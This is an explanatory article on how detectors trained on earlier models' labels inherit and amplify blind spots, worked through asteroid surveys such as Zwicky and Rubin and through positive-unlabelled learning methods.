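# Models trained on their own earlier outputs: how blind spots are inherited and amplified, with asteroid detection as the example

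## How a model's outputs end up in later training data

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People once supplied nearly all of those examples, but now an earlier model often labels, selects or generates them. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs help shape the data that it or its successor learns from. Feedback loops save much labour, and many work well. But whatever the earlier model missed is either absent from the new data or labelled "nothing there", so the successor can learn to miss it too.

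Asteroid detection is an unusually clear example of the problem. Astronomers know that their catalogues are incomplete and that software selects which specks of light are examined further. They can also measure directly what the software misses with an injection test, in which they insert artificial asteroids into real images and count how many the software finds.

### Hits, misses and blind spots

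A training example is an input paired with an answer, called a label. In asteroid detection, the input is typically a small cut-out from a telescope image, and the label is "asteroid" or "no asteroid". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The labels are the only source of correct answers in this process, so if a cut-out contains a faint asteroid but is labelled "no asteroid", training moves the model towards the wrong answer.

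The finished program is a detector. It gives each new cut-out a score, say between 0 and 1, and reports a find whenever the score exceeds a threshold that its operators have chosen. Take an invented case of 1,000 cut-outs, 100 of which contain an asteroid:

| | Detector reports a find | Detector reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No asteroid | 10 | 890 | 900 |

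Completeness, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of reported finds that are real. If there are 100 real objects and the detector reports 90 finds, 80 of them real, completeness is 80% and precision is about 89%. Lowering the detection threshold raises completeness but reduces precision. With a lower threshold, the detector might report 150 finds, 90 of them real. Completeness would then be 90% and precision 60%, and someone would have to reject 60 false alarms.

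Neither figure shows which asteroids the detector missed. Suppose 80 of the 100 lie in sparse parts of the sky and 20 in front of the dense star fields of the Milky Way. A detector that misses one asteroid in five at random finds 64 of the first group and 16 of the second. Another detector finds 78 of the 80 and only 2 of the 20. Both have a completeness of 80%. The first detector misses asteroids by chance, so a second look will often find them. The second has a blind spot, a kind of real object that it rarely or never finds, and a second look with the same software will mostly miss the same asteroids.

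Crowded star fields do seem to make objects harder to detect. In October 2026 astronomers announced a large body beyond Pluto, 2026 ED138, which the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile had photographed between March and July. It may be among the largest objects in its region, according to SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory's *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory reveals its first dwarf planet candidate* (2026). Estimates put it between 600 and 1,500 kilometres across. Greenwood (2026), in *Scientists may have found new dwarf planet*, suggests that it escaped notice despite its size because it currently lies in front of the dense star fields along the Milky Way's plane. One object cannot establish how often this happens, but crowding could explain a blind spot because it would affect every similar object in the same place.

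Suppose a new detector is trained and tested on the second detector's finds, which consist of 78 asteroids from sparse fields and 2 from crowded ones. If it finds the same 78 but misses the other 2, it scores 97.5% on the test, although its real completeness is 78%. It finds none of the 20 asteroids in crowded fields, where the second detector found 2. A detector inherits a blind spot when it misses what its predecessor missed, and amplifies the blind spot when it misses even more of the same kind of object, as here. The test barely reveals either problem, because it doesn't include the 18 crowded-field asteroids that the second detector missed, and missing the other 2 lowers the score by only 2.5 points.

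### Labelling, selecting and writing

An earlier model can shape later data by assigning the labels. For example, an email provider might retrain its spam filter every month, using the folder where each message ended up as its label. The old filter put most of the messages there. If it let a new kind of scam through and the recipients ignored the message, the scam enters the next round of training labelled as honest mail. Engineers also reuse a model's labels on purpose, because labelling by hand is slow and expensive. Self-training means training a model on labels that it or an earlier version assigned.

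Selection can do damage even if every label is correct. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned down would have. If the model wrongly rated some group of reliable people as bad risks, the bank's files contain few members of that group, and the next model will have little data to correct the error. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a difference between the cases on record and the cases that exist, caused by how a person or program chose the recorded ones.

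In the remaining route, the model writes the examples itself. For instance, a shop might publish product descriptions drafted by a language model, and a year later a developer might collect them with other web text to train a new language model. Such examples are called synthetic data, a term that also covers the output of simulators. The gaps in a simulator that draws artificial asteroids come from what people didn't think to include in its equations and brightness ranges, whereas a generative model's gaps come from what its training data lacked.

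Some of these errors are easier to find afterwards than others. A person could open the file and correct a wrong label, but a case that nobody selected has no entry to correct. Model-written examples may each look good even when unusual kinds have become scarce, and checking examples one at a time won't reveal the scarcity.

One system can use models to write, label and select training data. A company training a chatbot may have an older model write ten answers to each question, have a second model grade them, and keep only the highest-graded answers. An asteroid survey combines labelling and selection whenever a classifier rejects a candidate, no human looks at it, and the archive stores the rejection as "no asteroid".

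### Early warnings

Engineers at Google described the selection problem early. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes what they learned from maintaining large commercial systems. It lists feedback loops as a form of technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. According to the paper, live models that update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour, which makes that behaviour hard to predict before release.

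Sculley and colleagues separated direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on, as in the bank example. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the world. For example, one program might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving either program changes how visitors click on both the products and the reviews. The two systems can also belong to different companies. They mention stock-market models at two rival investment firms, where a bug in one model could alter the other's trading.

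For direct loops, they suggested adding some randomness to the choices or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. The bank could add randomness by lending to a small random share of the people its model would refuse and seeing who repays. The paper is a warning based on practical experience, and it reports no experiment that measures how large such effects become. According to the paper, loops are harder to notice when they act gradually, for instance when engineers update a model only occasionally.

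Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the phrase "model collapse" later, in 2023, to describe a problem with the writing route. Generative models that learn, generation after generation, from model-generated data can lose rare cases first and then most of their variety. Here too, the early stage is easy to overlook, because average performance can hold steady or even improve while the rare cases disappear.

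### One asteroid's way through a survey

In a survey the routes are easiest to see by following a single object. Fraser (2024), in *Detecting Moving Objects With Machine Learning*, describes the usual procedure, with ATLAS, a survey that watches for asteroids that might hit the Earth, as the simplest case. The order varies a little between surveys. Some run an automatic classifier on single spots of light, before any grouping. In ATLAS an asteroid's passage goes roughly like this:

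1. **Exposure.** The telescope takes four 30-second images of the same patch of sky within an hour. If the asteroid is too faint or outside the patch, the miss leaves no record.
2. **Subtraction.** Software subtracts a reference image of the same patch. Stars and galaxies cancel, and whatever has moved or changed remains. The cancelling is imperfect, and the debris around a bright star can hide an asteroid. Again there is no record of the miss.
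3. **Candidate detection.** A program lists the spots that stand out from the background. Cosmic rays, camera defects and plain noise get onto the list as well. An asteroid just under the limit does not, and this too leaves no record.
4. **Tracklet.** Over an hour most asteroids move in nearly a straight line. The program looks for spots that fit such a path at a believable speed and groups them into a tracklet, a short series of detections thought to show one moving object. If too few of the asteroid's spots made the list, the ones that did remain as strays, with nothing to connect them.
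5. **Automatic classifier.** A neural network examines the four images and scores them for eight classes. Three are real (fast objects that leave streaks, slow ones that look like points, and comets) and five are spurious, among them the spikes of light around bright stars. A mistake at this step does leave a record, and the record is wrong.
6. **Human check.** A person looks at what survives. Fraser notes that this checking can take up a huge part of the human effort in a project, which is the main reason for putting a classifier in front of it.
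7. **Follow-up.** Astronomers observe the candidate again on other nights, to confirm it and establish its orbit. If nobody does so in time, its predicted position becomes too vague to find it again.
8. **Catalogue.** The Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for such observations, checks the orbit and gives the object a designation.

Even when the catalogue has no record of an object, the images of it survive. *Claude and I Found a Dwarf Planet Candidate* (Wolk, 2026) describes how a search with Anthropic's Claude model found a distant object, about 590 kilometres wide on the best estimate, in Rubin's 2025 data. By testing some 50 billion possible orbits against old public images, the search then located the same object in 13 pictures taken between 2013 and 2019. Like ED138, it turned up in a crowded strip of the Milky Way. It had been in the archives for twelve years, but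 a detector trained from the catalogue would have had no example of it.

The Rubin Observatory replaces the four quick exposures with a rule that spans several nights. The observatory's *Small body tracklet linking and orbit fitting* explains that a tracklet needs at least two images from one night, and a candidate discovery needs tracklets from three different nights within 14 days. The rule excludes many false combinations, but it also magnifies any weakness in the detector. Suppose the software detects an asteroid in each image with probability *p*, independently, and the telescope takes two images on each of exactly three nights. All six detections must succeed, so the chance of a discovery is *p*⁶, which is 74% when *p* is 0.95 and under 2% when *p* is 0.5. If the telescope observes on five nights in the window and any three are enough, those chances rise to about 99% and 10%. So even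 with five nights, an asteroid that the software detects in half its images goes undiscovered about nine times out of ten. Real misses are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.

The last check is deliberately strict. The Minor Planet Center's *Newsletter* (2026) describes how the center handled roughly 20,000 candidate discoveries that the Rubin team sent on a single night in February. The center compares every tracklet with the orbits of known objects. When none matches, it fits an orbit to the observations and rejects the link if the fit is poor. The Rubin team submits only conservative links, a strategy it developed with the center to keep false associations low.

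Under Rubin Observatory's *Guidance for submitting Rubin (X05) Solar System discoveries to the MPC* (2026), dated 1 December, outsiders who search Rubin's data must also get Rubin's approval for their finds before the Minor Planet Center will consider them. For now, Rubin asks them to concentrate on unusual or urgent objects and on two early data releases, and to hold back general finds from its nightly alerts, whose error rates it is still working out. They can still publish elsewhere.

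This caution is justified. The Minor Planet Center's *Singletons and Archival Observations Committee (SARC)* points out that one erroneous measurement can change an orbit, and with it the calculated probability that an asteroid will strike the Earth. A catalogue used for these calculations should favour precision, even though this makes it less complete. Anyone who reuses the catalogue as training data inherits its omissions as well as its accuracy.

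### The present scale

About 1.45 to 1.5 million asteroids were known before the Rubin Observatory began its surveys in 2025 (EarthSky, 2026). On 2 April 2026, the observatory announced more than 11,000 new ones, which the Minor Planet Center had confirmed. They included 33 near-Earth objects, and the same data contained roughly 380 objects beyond Neptune. The observatory had submitted about a million observations made over a month and a half, which also covered more than 80,000 known asteroids, including some that astronomers had lost track of.

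All of that came from preliminary data. The observatory began its main ten-year survey at the end of June (Department of Energy, *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie*, 2026) and will cover the southern sky every few nights.

According to the same April announcement, astronomers estimate that they have identified only about 40% of the near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres, the size at which an impact could devastate a region. Rubin Observatory expects to raise that to around 70%. Many of the missing objects were too faint for earlier telescopes or in the wrong part of the sky, so software accounts for at most part of the gap. But the objects available for training are the known 40%, which are not a random sample of the whole.

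Scientists at the Rubin Observatory expect about 11,000 more discoveries every two to three nights in the survey's early years. In February, the Minor Planet Center was still giving Rubin's submissions an extra round of manual vetting. With four or five thousand new asteroids a night and far more false candidates, software will have to make most of the decisions about which candidates a person sees.

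## How a missed object becomes a negative example

A detector needs both positive and negative training examples, but an asteroid catalogue lists only positives, so whoever builds the training set usually takes the negatives from everything the catalogue leaves out. Biologists face the same difficulty. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. According to the paper, a biologist asked for proteins that are not involved can only answer "all other proteins". But some of those proteins do belong in the database, and the work aimed to find them.

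In an asteroid survey, the negative examples include asteroids that the earlier detector missed. Their cut-outs are labelled "no asteroid" in the training set, which also lowers the successor's score for anything that looks like them. Powell, Martinez-Palomera and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in images from NASA's TESS satellite and call it "counter-training" in *Trajectory-Agnostic Asteroid Detection in TESS with Deep Learning*.

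### The score that the successor learns

Let *x* stand for the appearance of an input, meaning everything in it that the successor can use. For a cut-out, that is the pixels. Two chances matter:

- *p*(*x*) is the chance that an input of appearance *x* holds a real object.
- *e*(*x*) is the chance that the earlier detector labelled a real object of appearance *x*. Statisticians call it the propensity score.

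Suppose the earlier detector never labelled an empty cut-out "asteroid". A cut-out then carries that label only if it holds an asteroid and the earlier detector caught it. Among all inputs of appearance *x*, the share with the label is therefore

*p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*).

A well-fitted successor, one with enough data and flexibility to match the labels closely, learns this product as its score. If 100 cut-outs look the same and 30 of them are labelled "asteroid", the successor has to give all 100 the same score, *q*. Under the most common training rule, the penalty is −ln *q* for each cut-out with the label and −ln(1 − *q*) for each one without. The total penalty is smallest at *q* = 0.30. It depends only on the labels, so the successor still learns a score of 0.30 even if all 100 cut-outs hold asteroids and the right score is 1.

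So the score estimates how often the earlier detector would have labelled such a cut-out. It equals the probability of an asteroid only where *e*(*x*) is 1.

### A thousand asteroids

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 asteroids, 800 are bright and 200 are faint. The earlier detector finds 760 of the bright ones (95%) and 60 of the faint ones (30%). Its completeness is 820 out of 1,000, or 82%, and faint asteroids make up 7% of its catalogue instead of 20%. What a successor learns from this catalogue depends on why the earlier detector missed the other 180 asteroids.

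Perhaps the predecessor missed every asteroid in the glare of a bright star, 40 of the bright asteroids and 140 of the faint ones, and found the other 820. The glare is visible in the cut-outs, so the successor can learn this rule exactly. It scores asteroids outside the glare 1 and those inside it 0, and finds the same 820. We call this the copying successor.

The misses may instead have come from thin cloud on the nights when the earlier detector was running, while the successor trains on pictures of the same asteroids from other, clear nights. These pictures don't show which asteroids the cloud hid, so the successor can use only brightness. It gives every bright asteroid a score of 0.95 and every faint one 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, this "bright-only successor" finds all 800 bright asteroids and none of the faint ones. Overall completeness falls only from 82% to 80%, but completeness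 for faint asteroids falls from 30% to zero.

The earlier detector found faint asteroids some of the time, and its successor's scores accurately reflect that rate. The problem arises when the threshold turns those scores into yes-or-no decisions, because objects that score 0.95 are then always counted as asteroids and objects that score 0.30 never are.

### Empty images that look like asteroids

The example assumes that no empty cut-out looks like an asteroid, so *p*(*x*) is 1 for both bright and faint asteroids. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 is then enough for the bright-only successor to find all 1,000 asteroids with no false alarms.

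Real images contain a lot of noise that looks like faint asteroids. Suppose 300 empty cut-outs look exactly like the 200 that contain faint asteroids. Then *p*(*x*) for this appearance is 200 out of 500, or 0.4, and the successor's score falls from 0.30 to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A threshold of 0.10 would still recover every faint asteroid, but it would also admit 300 false alarms, reducing precision to 77%. With 9,800 look-alikes, which is probably more realistic for the faintest objects, the score is 0.006, and any threshold low enough to catch the faint asteroids lowers precision to about 9%.

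Missing labels cause only part of this problem. With complete labels and 300 look-alikes, faint candidates would score 0.4, still under the threshold of 0.5, and operators would face the same choice between missed asteroids and false alarms. Missing labels do separate harm when they change the order of the scores. Suppose there is also a group of blurred candidates, of which only 20% are real, and the earlier detector labelled 95% of the real ones. Blurred candidates would score 0.19 and faint ones only 0.12, even though a faint candidate is twice as likely to be an asteroid. Operators who gradually lower the threshold would reach the blurred candidates first and spend their checking time on the worse group.

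The order stays the same if *e*(*x*) never falls as *p*(*x*) rises, meaning the earlier detector was at least as good at labelling the clearer cases. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a more general result for a broad range of input-dependent label errors. Faintness alone may not change the order much, because faint candidates are both more doubtful and less often labelled. Crowded star fields are more worrying, because the earlier detector may have missed asteroids in them that are clear in the successor's images.

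### Testing against the old catalogue

Engineers normally test a detector on examples that they held back from training. If those examples come from the old catalogue, the results look like this, with a perfect detector added for comparison:

| | Finds | Completeness against old catalogue | Precision against old catalogue | True completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying successor | 760 bright, 60 faint | 100% | 100% | 82% |
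| Bright-only successor | 800 bright | 93% | 95% | 80% |
| Perfect detector | 800 bright, 200 faint | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The bright-only successor finds 760 of the 820 catalogued asteroids, or 93%. It also finds 40 bright asteroids that the earlier detector missed, and the test counts these as false alarms. For the perfect detector, the test counts 180 real asteroids as false alarms. Anyone who picked a detector by this test would choose the copying successor over the perfect one.

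It is possible to say exactly how far the test flatters a detector. Let *f* be 1 for a real object that the detector finds and 0 for one that it misses. True completeness is the average of *f* over all real objects. The test sees only labelled objects, so in effect it weights each object by *e*:

test completeness − true completeness = covariance(*e*, *f*) / average(*e*).

The covariance is positive when the new detector tends to find the same objects as the old one, so the more similar their blind spots, the more the test overstates the new detector's performance. The gap is 12.7 points for the bright-only successor and 18 points for the copying successor.

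Test sets labelled by people have this fault too. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) rechecked four collections of photographs widely used to train and test object detectors. Several people in turn marked anything the others had overlooked, and then at least 11 people judged each object. The number of objects rose by 5% in one collection, 9% in another, 40% in COCO (everyday scenes) and 60% in KITTI (street scenes). Part of the increase comes from areas the original labellers had deliberately set aside. Most of the additions were small, half-hidden or tightly packed. In COCO, the team counted 16,219 missing objects, but only 2,685 after excluding objects less than 40 pixels high and those on which the judges agreed less firmly.

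With the fuller labels, the detectors' scores changed noticeably, but their ranking stayed much the same. An old test set can be a poor guide to how much a detector misses and still show which of two detectors is better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that it does so on average if *e* is the same for every real object. Their measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random real object above a random empty input (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If a share *h* of the unlabelled inputs are real objects, a detector is equally likely to score a labelled object above or below one of them. The AUC measured on the test set is therefore (1 − *h*) × the true AUC + *h*/2, which always rises when the true AUC rises.

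*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* also shows how to recover the true performance figures if the share of real positives among the unlabelled examples is known. But the perfect detector in the table scored lower than a copy because *e* varied. Rankings among existing detectors may be stable partly because they all do poorly on the same small and half-hidden objects.

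### When every object had the same chance of a label

Positive-unlabelled learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data of this kind, treats an example without a label as undecided. In the simplest version, Elkan and Noto assume that *e*(*x*) is a constant, *c*, so that the labelled examples are a random sample of the positive ones. The successor's score is then *c* × *p*(*x*), and dividing it by *c* gives *p*(*x*).

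If the earlier detector had labelled a random 30% of all asteroids, bright or faint, every asteroid in the example would score 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, the successor would report nothing. Dividing the scores by 0.3, or equivalently lowering the threshold to half of *c* (0.15), would let it find them all.

The constant *c* is unknown, but Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the scores of labelled examples that were not used in training. An input that is certainly real has *p*(*x*) = 1, so its score should equal *c*. In an artificial test where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.193 from only 20 labelled examples. The method requires scores that behave like true probabilities, which many training methods don't produce without an extra adjustment. It also requires labelled examples with no look-alikes, which would pull the average below *c*.

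They then tried it on the protein database, using 2,453 catalogued proteins and 4,906 unlabelled ones. Earlier checks by hand had shown that 348 of the unlabelled proteins belonged in the database. A classifier trained on the correct labels was right 96.0% of the time. One trained on the incomplete labels and then rescaled reached 95.0%. A variant that counted each unlabelled protein as partly positive and partly negative, in proportion to its estimated chance of belonging, reached 95.7%. These are good results, but about 88% of the real members were already labelled.

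Constant *e* is a strong assumption, and it fails in the asteroid example. Suppose the engineers apply the recipe to the bright-only successor anyway. The 820 catalogued asteroids have an average score of 0.90, so the new threshold is 0.45. Faint asteroids score 0.30, which is still below it. The engineers could notice the problem, though, because bright asteroids get a "probability" of 0.95/0.90, which is more than 1. If *e* were constant, no score could exceed *c*.

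### When the chance of a label varies

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives a method for cases where *e* varies with *x* and its values are known. If the earlier detector labels only 30% of faint asteroids, each faint asteroid in the catalogue represents 1/0.3, or about 3.3, real ones, so it gets a weight of 3.3 as a positive example. The other 2.3 are unlabelled and still counted as negatives, so the method cancels them by adding a copy of the labelled asteroid as a negative example with a weight of −2.3.

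In the asteroid example, the 60 faint finds count as 60/0.3 = 200 positives, and their negative copies cancel the 140 faint asteroids mislabelled as negatives. The 760 bright finds count as 800 positives, and their negative copies cancel the 40 mislabelled bright ones. On average, training with these weights gives the same result as training on complete labels.

The weights are accurate only if the values of *e* are. If *e* is wrongly set at 60% for faint asteroids, the 60 that the earlier detector found count as 100, and the other 100 are still treated as negatives. Small values of *e* also make the result depend on chance. With *e* at 1%, the earlier detector would label about two of the 200 faint asteroids, each with a weight of 100, and the successor would learn what faint asteroids look like from those two alone.

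The main obstacle is finding *e*(*x*), because the data show only the product *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*). A score of 0.30 fits equally well if all such candidates are asteroids and the earlier detector labelled 30% of them, if 60% are and it labelled half, or if 30% are and it labelled every one. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues point out in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that infinitely many pairs of *p* and *e* explain the data perfectly. In one of these pairs, *e* is 1 everywhere, meaning the earlier detector missed nothing, and more data of the same kind can't rule that pair out.

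Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion about label errors in general. If the error rate varies from input to input, learning a reliable model requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Without either, they find, no method has a better guarantee than training on the labels as they are.

A simulation shows how badly a clever correction can go wrong. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, study patients who will eventually get a diagnosis but haven't had it by the time the records end. They simulated 4,000 people with four measured traits each. Two traits determined who had the condition, and the other two determined how soon a doctor would diagnose it. Half the people had the condition, and half of those had no diagnosis yet. The table gives average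 AUCs for two versions of one correction method, next to plain training that counts everyone without a diagnosis as healthy:

| Simulated data | No correction | Correction, all four traits allowed to affect diagnosis | Correction, told which two traits affect diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Likelier cases diagnosed later | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Timing of diagnosis unrelated to traits | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

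A model trained on the true answers would score 0.90. The method reaches that score every time when it is given the traits that drive diagnosis. When it has to infer those traits, it scores lower than training without correction, because it fails to separate having the condition from being diagnosed with it. When diagnosis doesn't depend on the traits, *e* is constant, and training without correction ranks people correctly.

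### Where the outside information comes from

Bekker and colleagues show why it helps to know what the labelling depended on, which is one kind of outside information. If *e* depends only on how crowded the field is, for example, an engineer can sort the images by crowding. Within each group *e* is then constant, so the easier methods apply if their own assumptions hold. Survey teams often know something like this about their software.

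Knowing that there are no look-alikes also helps, because *p*(*x*) is then 1 for every real object and the successor's score is *e*(*x*) itself. Gerych and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for ordinary photographs, where an object is either in the picture or not, but it is plainly unreasonable for specks near a telescope's noise limit.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use a separate estimate of how likely each labelled example is to be real, such as the share of human checkers who voted for it. Suppose faint candidates score 0.12 and checkers put the chance that they are real at 0.4. Dividing 0.12 by 0.4 gives an *e* of 0.3. For ranking, the estimates only need to put the examples in the right order. The paper mentions that existing classifiers could supply them, but that would be risky in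 a feedback loop, because an earlier model that underrates faint asteroids would get the order wrong where the correction matters.

When nobody can say what drives the labelling, a model can use the dates of the labels instead. Weng and Engelhard also analysed the records of 33,137 children, 1.28% of whom had an autism diagnosis. The data were too complex for anyone to name the traits that affect when a child is diagnosed. A neural network that also used the dates of diagnosis gave the best results. Methods that didn't use dates did less well, but still clearly better than treating every undiagnosed child as a negative.

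Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, adjust the threshold instead of estimating *e*(*x*). They show that the assumption this requires about the labelling is looser than several earlier ones. In object detection, a few hand-labelled images can help recover missed objects. *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes a method called "object completion" for cases where a "teacher" model labels images for a "student". If a real object scores below the teacher's threshold, the student gets no signal from it. Object completion compares the teacher's rejected candidates with the hand labels, learns which rejects tend to be real, and restores similar ones in other images.

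Wang and colleagues compared many algorithms under the same conditions, with a constant *e*, and none performed best on every dataset and measure. Some of the early, simple algorithms did well.

All the weighting methods need *e*(*x*) to be above zero for every kind of real object. If the earlier detector never labelled an asteroid in a bright star's glare, there is no find to weight more heavily, and 1/*e* is undefined. Reweighting therefore cannot repair the copying successor, because each of its predecessor's 820 finds has an *e* of 1 and the weighted total is still 820. The bright-only successor has lower completeness, but 60 labelled faint asteroids are enough for reweighting to correct it. Correcting the gap in the glare requires new labels from another telescope, a different program or a human search, though an injection test can at least reveal the gap.

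### Inheritance, amplification and repair

With a threshold *t*, a well-fitted successor finds objects of appearance *x* when *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*) is above *t*, which means when *e*(*x*) is above *t*/*p*(*x*). It misses all the others. Three outcomes follow:

- **Inheritance.** Where *e*(*x*) is zero, the successor misses what its predecessor missed. This requires the cause of the misses to be visible in the successor's input.
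- **Amplification.** Where *e*(*x*) is above zero but no higher than *t*/*p*(*x*), the predecessor found some of these objects and the successor finds none.
- **Repair.** Where *e*(*x*) is above *t*/*p*(*x*), the successor finds every such object, including those its predecessor missed. Below that level, repair takes a lower threshold, at the price of more false alarms, or outside information about *e*(*x*), and it works only if *e*(*x*) isn't zero.

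Training on incomplete labels can produce a better detector, even if nobody intends it, when the earlier detector's misses were scattered and not too common. If the earlier detector had found 60% of the faint asteroids instead of 30%, the successor would have given each a score of 0.60 and found all 200.

Actual networks only approximate these rules, because they have limited data and treat similar inputs alike. This affects rare kinds of objects most. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compared two detectors' output with carefully corrected labels for pedestrians in KITTI. The detectors seldom reported small pedestrians, which the paper attributes to their rarity in the training data.

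Detectors can also lose objects for reasons other than missing labels. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) examines detectors that could recognise many kinds of object. After further training on just a few kinds, they were worse at finding the others. The training program had been using unlabelled objects in the new images as examples of background, but when the researchers stopped it from doing so, they recovered only 5% to 16% of the loss. A more thorough version recovered about 20% on the two datasets where they tried it. The rest must have come from other changes during the extra training. The asteroid case differs because the missed objects are the kind the detector should find, but even there, a new blind spot alone doesn't prove that bad labels caused it.

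The old labels become valuable once the successor, which finds only bright asteroids, has labelled the next set of images, because *e*(*x*) for faint asteroids is zero in the new data. The 60 faint finds that made repair possible are then available only if somebody kept them, along with a record of which detector made them and how often it missed such objects.

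## Asteroid detectors trained on earlier detections

Astronomers have trained new asteroid detectors on the detections of older ones. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey camera on a 1.2-metre telescope at Palomar Observatory in California, comes closest to a feedback loop, because its real training examples came from its own earlier detections. Teams working with NASA's TESS satellite and with a telescope in New Zealand took their examples from the worldwide catalogue. Their main difficulty was that some examples labelled as having no asteroid contained undiscovered ones.

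### The detectors already in use at Zwicky

An asteroid passing close to the Earth can cross more than 10 degrees of sky in a day. In a 30-second Zwicky exposure, it leaves a short streak instead of a dot. Software subtracts a reference image and lists every group of bright pixels that lie roughly in a line. Almost all of these detections are false, so a classifier has to reject most of them before a person looks at the rest.

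Ye, Masci and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Detection of Small Near-Earth Asteroids Using the Zwicky Transient Facility*, describe the first such classifier. They deliberately left real asteroids out of its training set. They had very few, at most ten sightings a night, and worried that because these were bright, the classifier would come to favour bright asteroids. The positives were about 50,000 simulated streaks inserted into real images, and the negatives were about 50,000 raw streaks chosen at random. About five of the negatives were probably real asteroids, since a night's 100,000 or so raw streaks might include ten real ones. Correctly labelled simulated streaks outnumbered these 10,000 to one, so the wrong labels can't have done much harm.

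The classifier passed 98% of the known asteroid streaks it received, but more streaks were lost before reaching it. When Ye and colleagues reprocessed images that catalogued fast asteroids had crossed, the software that lists raw streaks detected only about 72% of the sightings, even within the range of brightness and speed where it worked best.

*DeepStreaks* (Duev, Mahabal and colleagues, 2019) describes the neural networks that took over. They split the decision into three questions: whether the candidate looks like a streak, whether it is short (long streaks are nearly always satellites or aircraft), and whether it is a moving object rather than, say, a cosmic ray. Each question has three networks, and a candidate passes if at least one network per question scores it above 0.5.

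The starting training set held 1,000 streaks that human scanners had approved during 2018, 8,270 simulated streaks and 6,000 false ones. The scanners had seen only what the previous classifier let through, so the real examples had already been filtered twice. The team then ran the networks on a month of data, picked images with low, middling and high scores, labelled them by hand and retrained, repeating the process several times. Including low-scoring images was sensible because real streaks that the networks underrated could be added to the training set with the right label, but this could not recover streaks that never made the raw list.

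DeepStreaks cut scanning time from hours to under ten minutes a day. In one month the camera produced about 7 million raw streaks, of which the old classifier would have passed 1.7 million. DeepStreaks passed 33,000, and the scanners marked 270 of those as real. The networks accepted 202 of 210 streaks from known near-Earth objects, or 96%, but the pipeline had already detected all 210, so the figure excludes any streaks that earlier steps missed. The 210 streaks also came from October 2018 to January 2019, which overlaps with the period that supplied the training examples, so some may have been among the training examples.

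### Real, simulated and mixed training streaks

By 2025 the Zwicky system had found over 300 near-Earth objects from their streaks. In *Deep Learning to Improve the Discovery of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Irureta-Goyena, Helou and colleagues (2025) tried a different design, a single network that marks streaks directly in the full subtracted image, without a raw list. The survey's past detections were the obvious training examples. They show accurately what a streak looks like, but the team warned that training on them could restrict the new detector to asteroids identical to those already found.

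The team trained the same network three times. The first training set was 450 image cut-outs of asteroids that the existing pipeline had found between 2018 and 2023 and the Minor Planet Center had confirmed. The second was about 20,000 simulated streaks inserted into real images, and the third combined both sets. The simulated streaks had roughly the same distribution of brightness and length as the real ones, but the team filled some gaps and added more faint streaks.

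Every version went through two tests, except that the paper gives no result for the simulated-only version on the second:

| | Real streaks | Simulated streaks | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **115 asteroids found by the old pipeline** | | | |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| **Images with 317 scanner detections** | | | |
| Scanner detections found | 222 (70%) | no result | 252 (80%) |
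| Other valid streaks found | 656 | no result | 697 |
| False alarms | 10 | no result | 14 |

The three versions found 97, 96 and 98 of the 115 asteroids, differences that chance alone could easily produce. This is good evidence that simulated streaks can substitute for real ones, but it isn't evidence for or against the team's warning, because the old pipeline had found every asteroid in the test.

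However, most of the brightest streaks in this test either went undetected or were detected as two separate pieces. Bright asteroids were scarce in all three training sets. The team had deliberately left the very brightest out of the simulated set, because astronomers already know most of them and find them easily. Irureta-Goyena and colleagues think this scarcity may explain the misses. If so, a reasonable choice about what to simulate can create a blind spot for objects that are normally easy to find.

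The second test used 303 images from June 2024 in which the human scanners had marked 317 streaks. The Zwicky team member who normally verifies the scanners' work judged whether the new detectors' other detections were valid. Each version found more than twice as many additional valid streaks as the scanners had marked. The mixed version found 697, which brings the total to at least 1,014, so the old system had reported at most 31% of the valid streaks in those images. Irureta-Goyena and colleagues suspect that DeepStreaks had discarded many of the others before a person could see them, because it rejects any candidate that fails one of its three checks.

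That is far below the 96% that Duev and colleagues measured. Their figure is a share of the known asteroids that the pipeline had already detected, while this one is a share of every believable streak. Despite the different denominators, the contrast shows that the 96% was a poor guide to what was missing.

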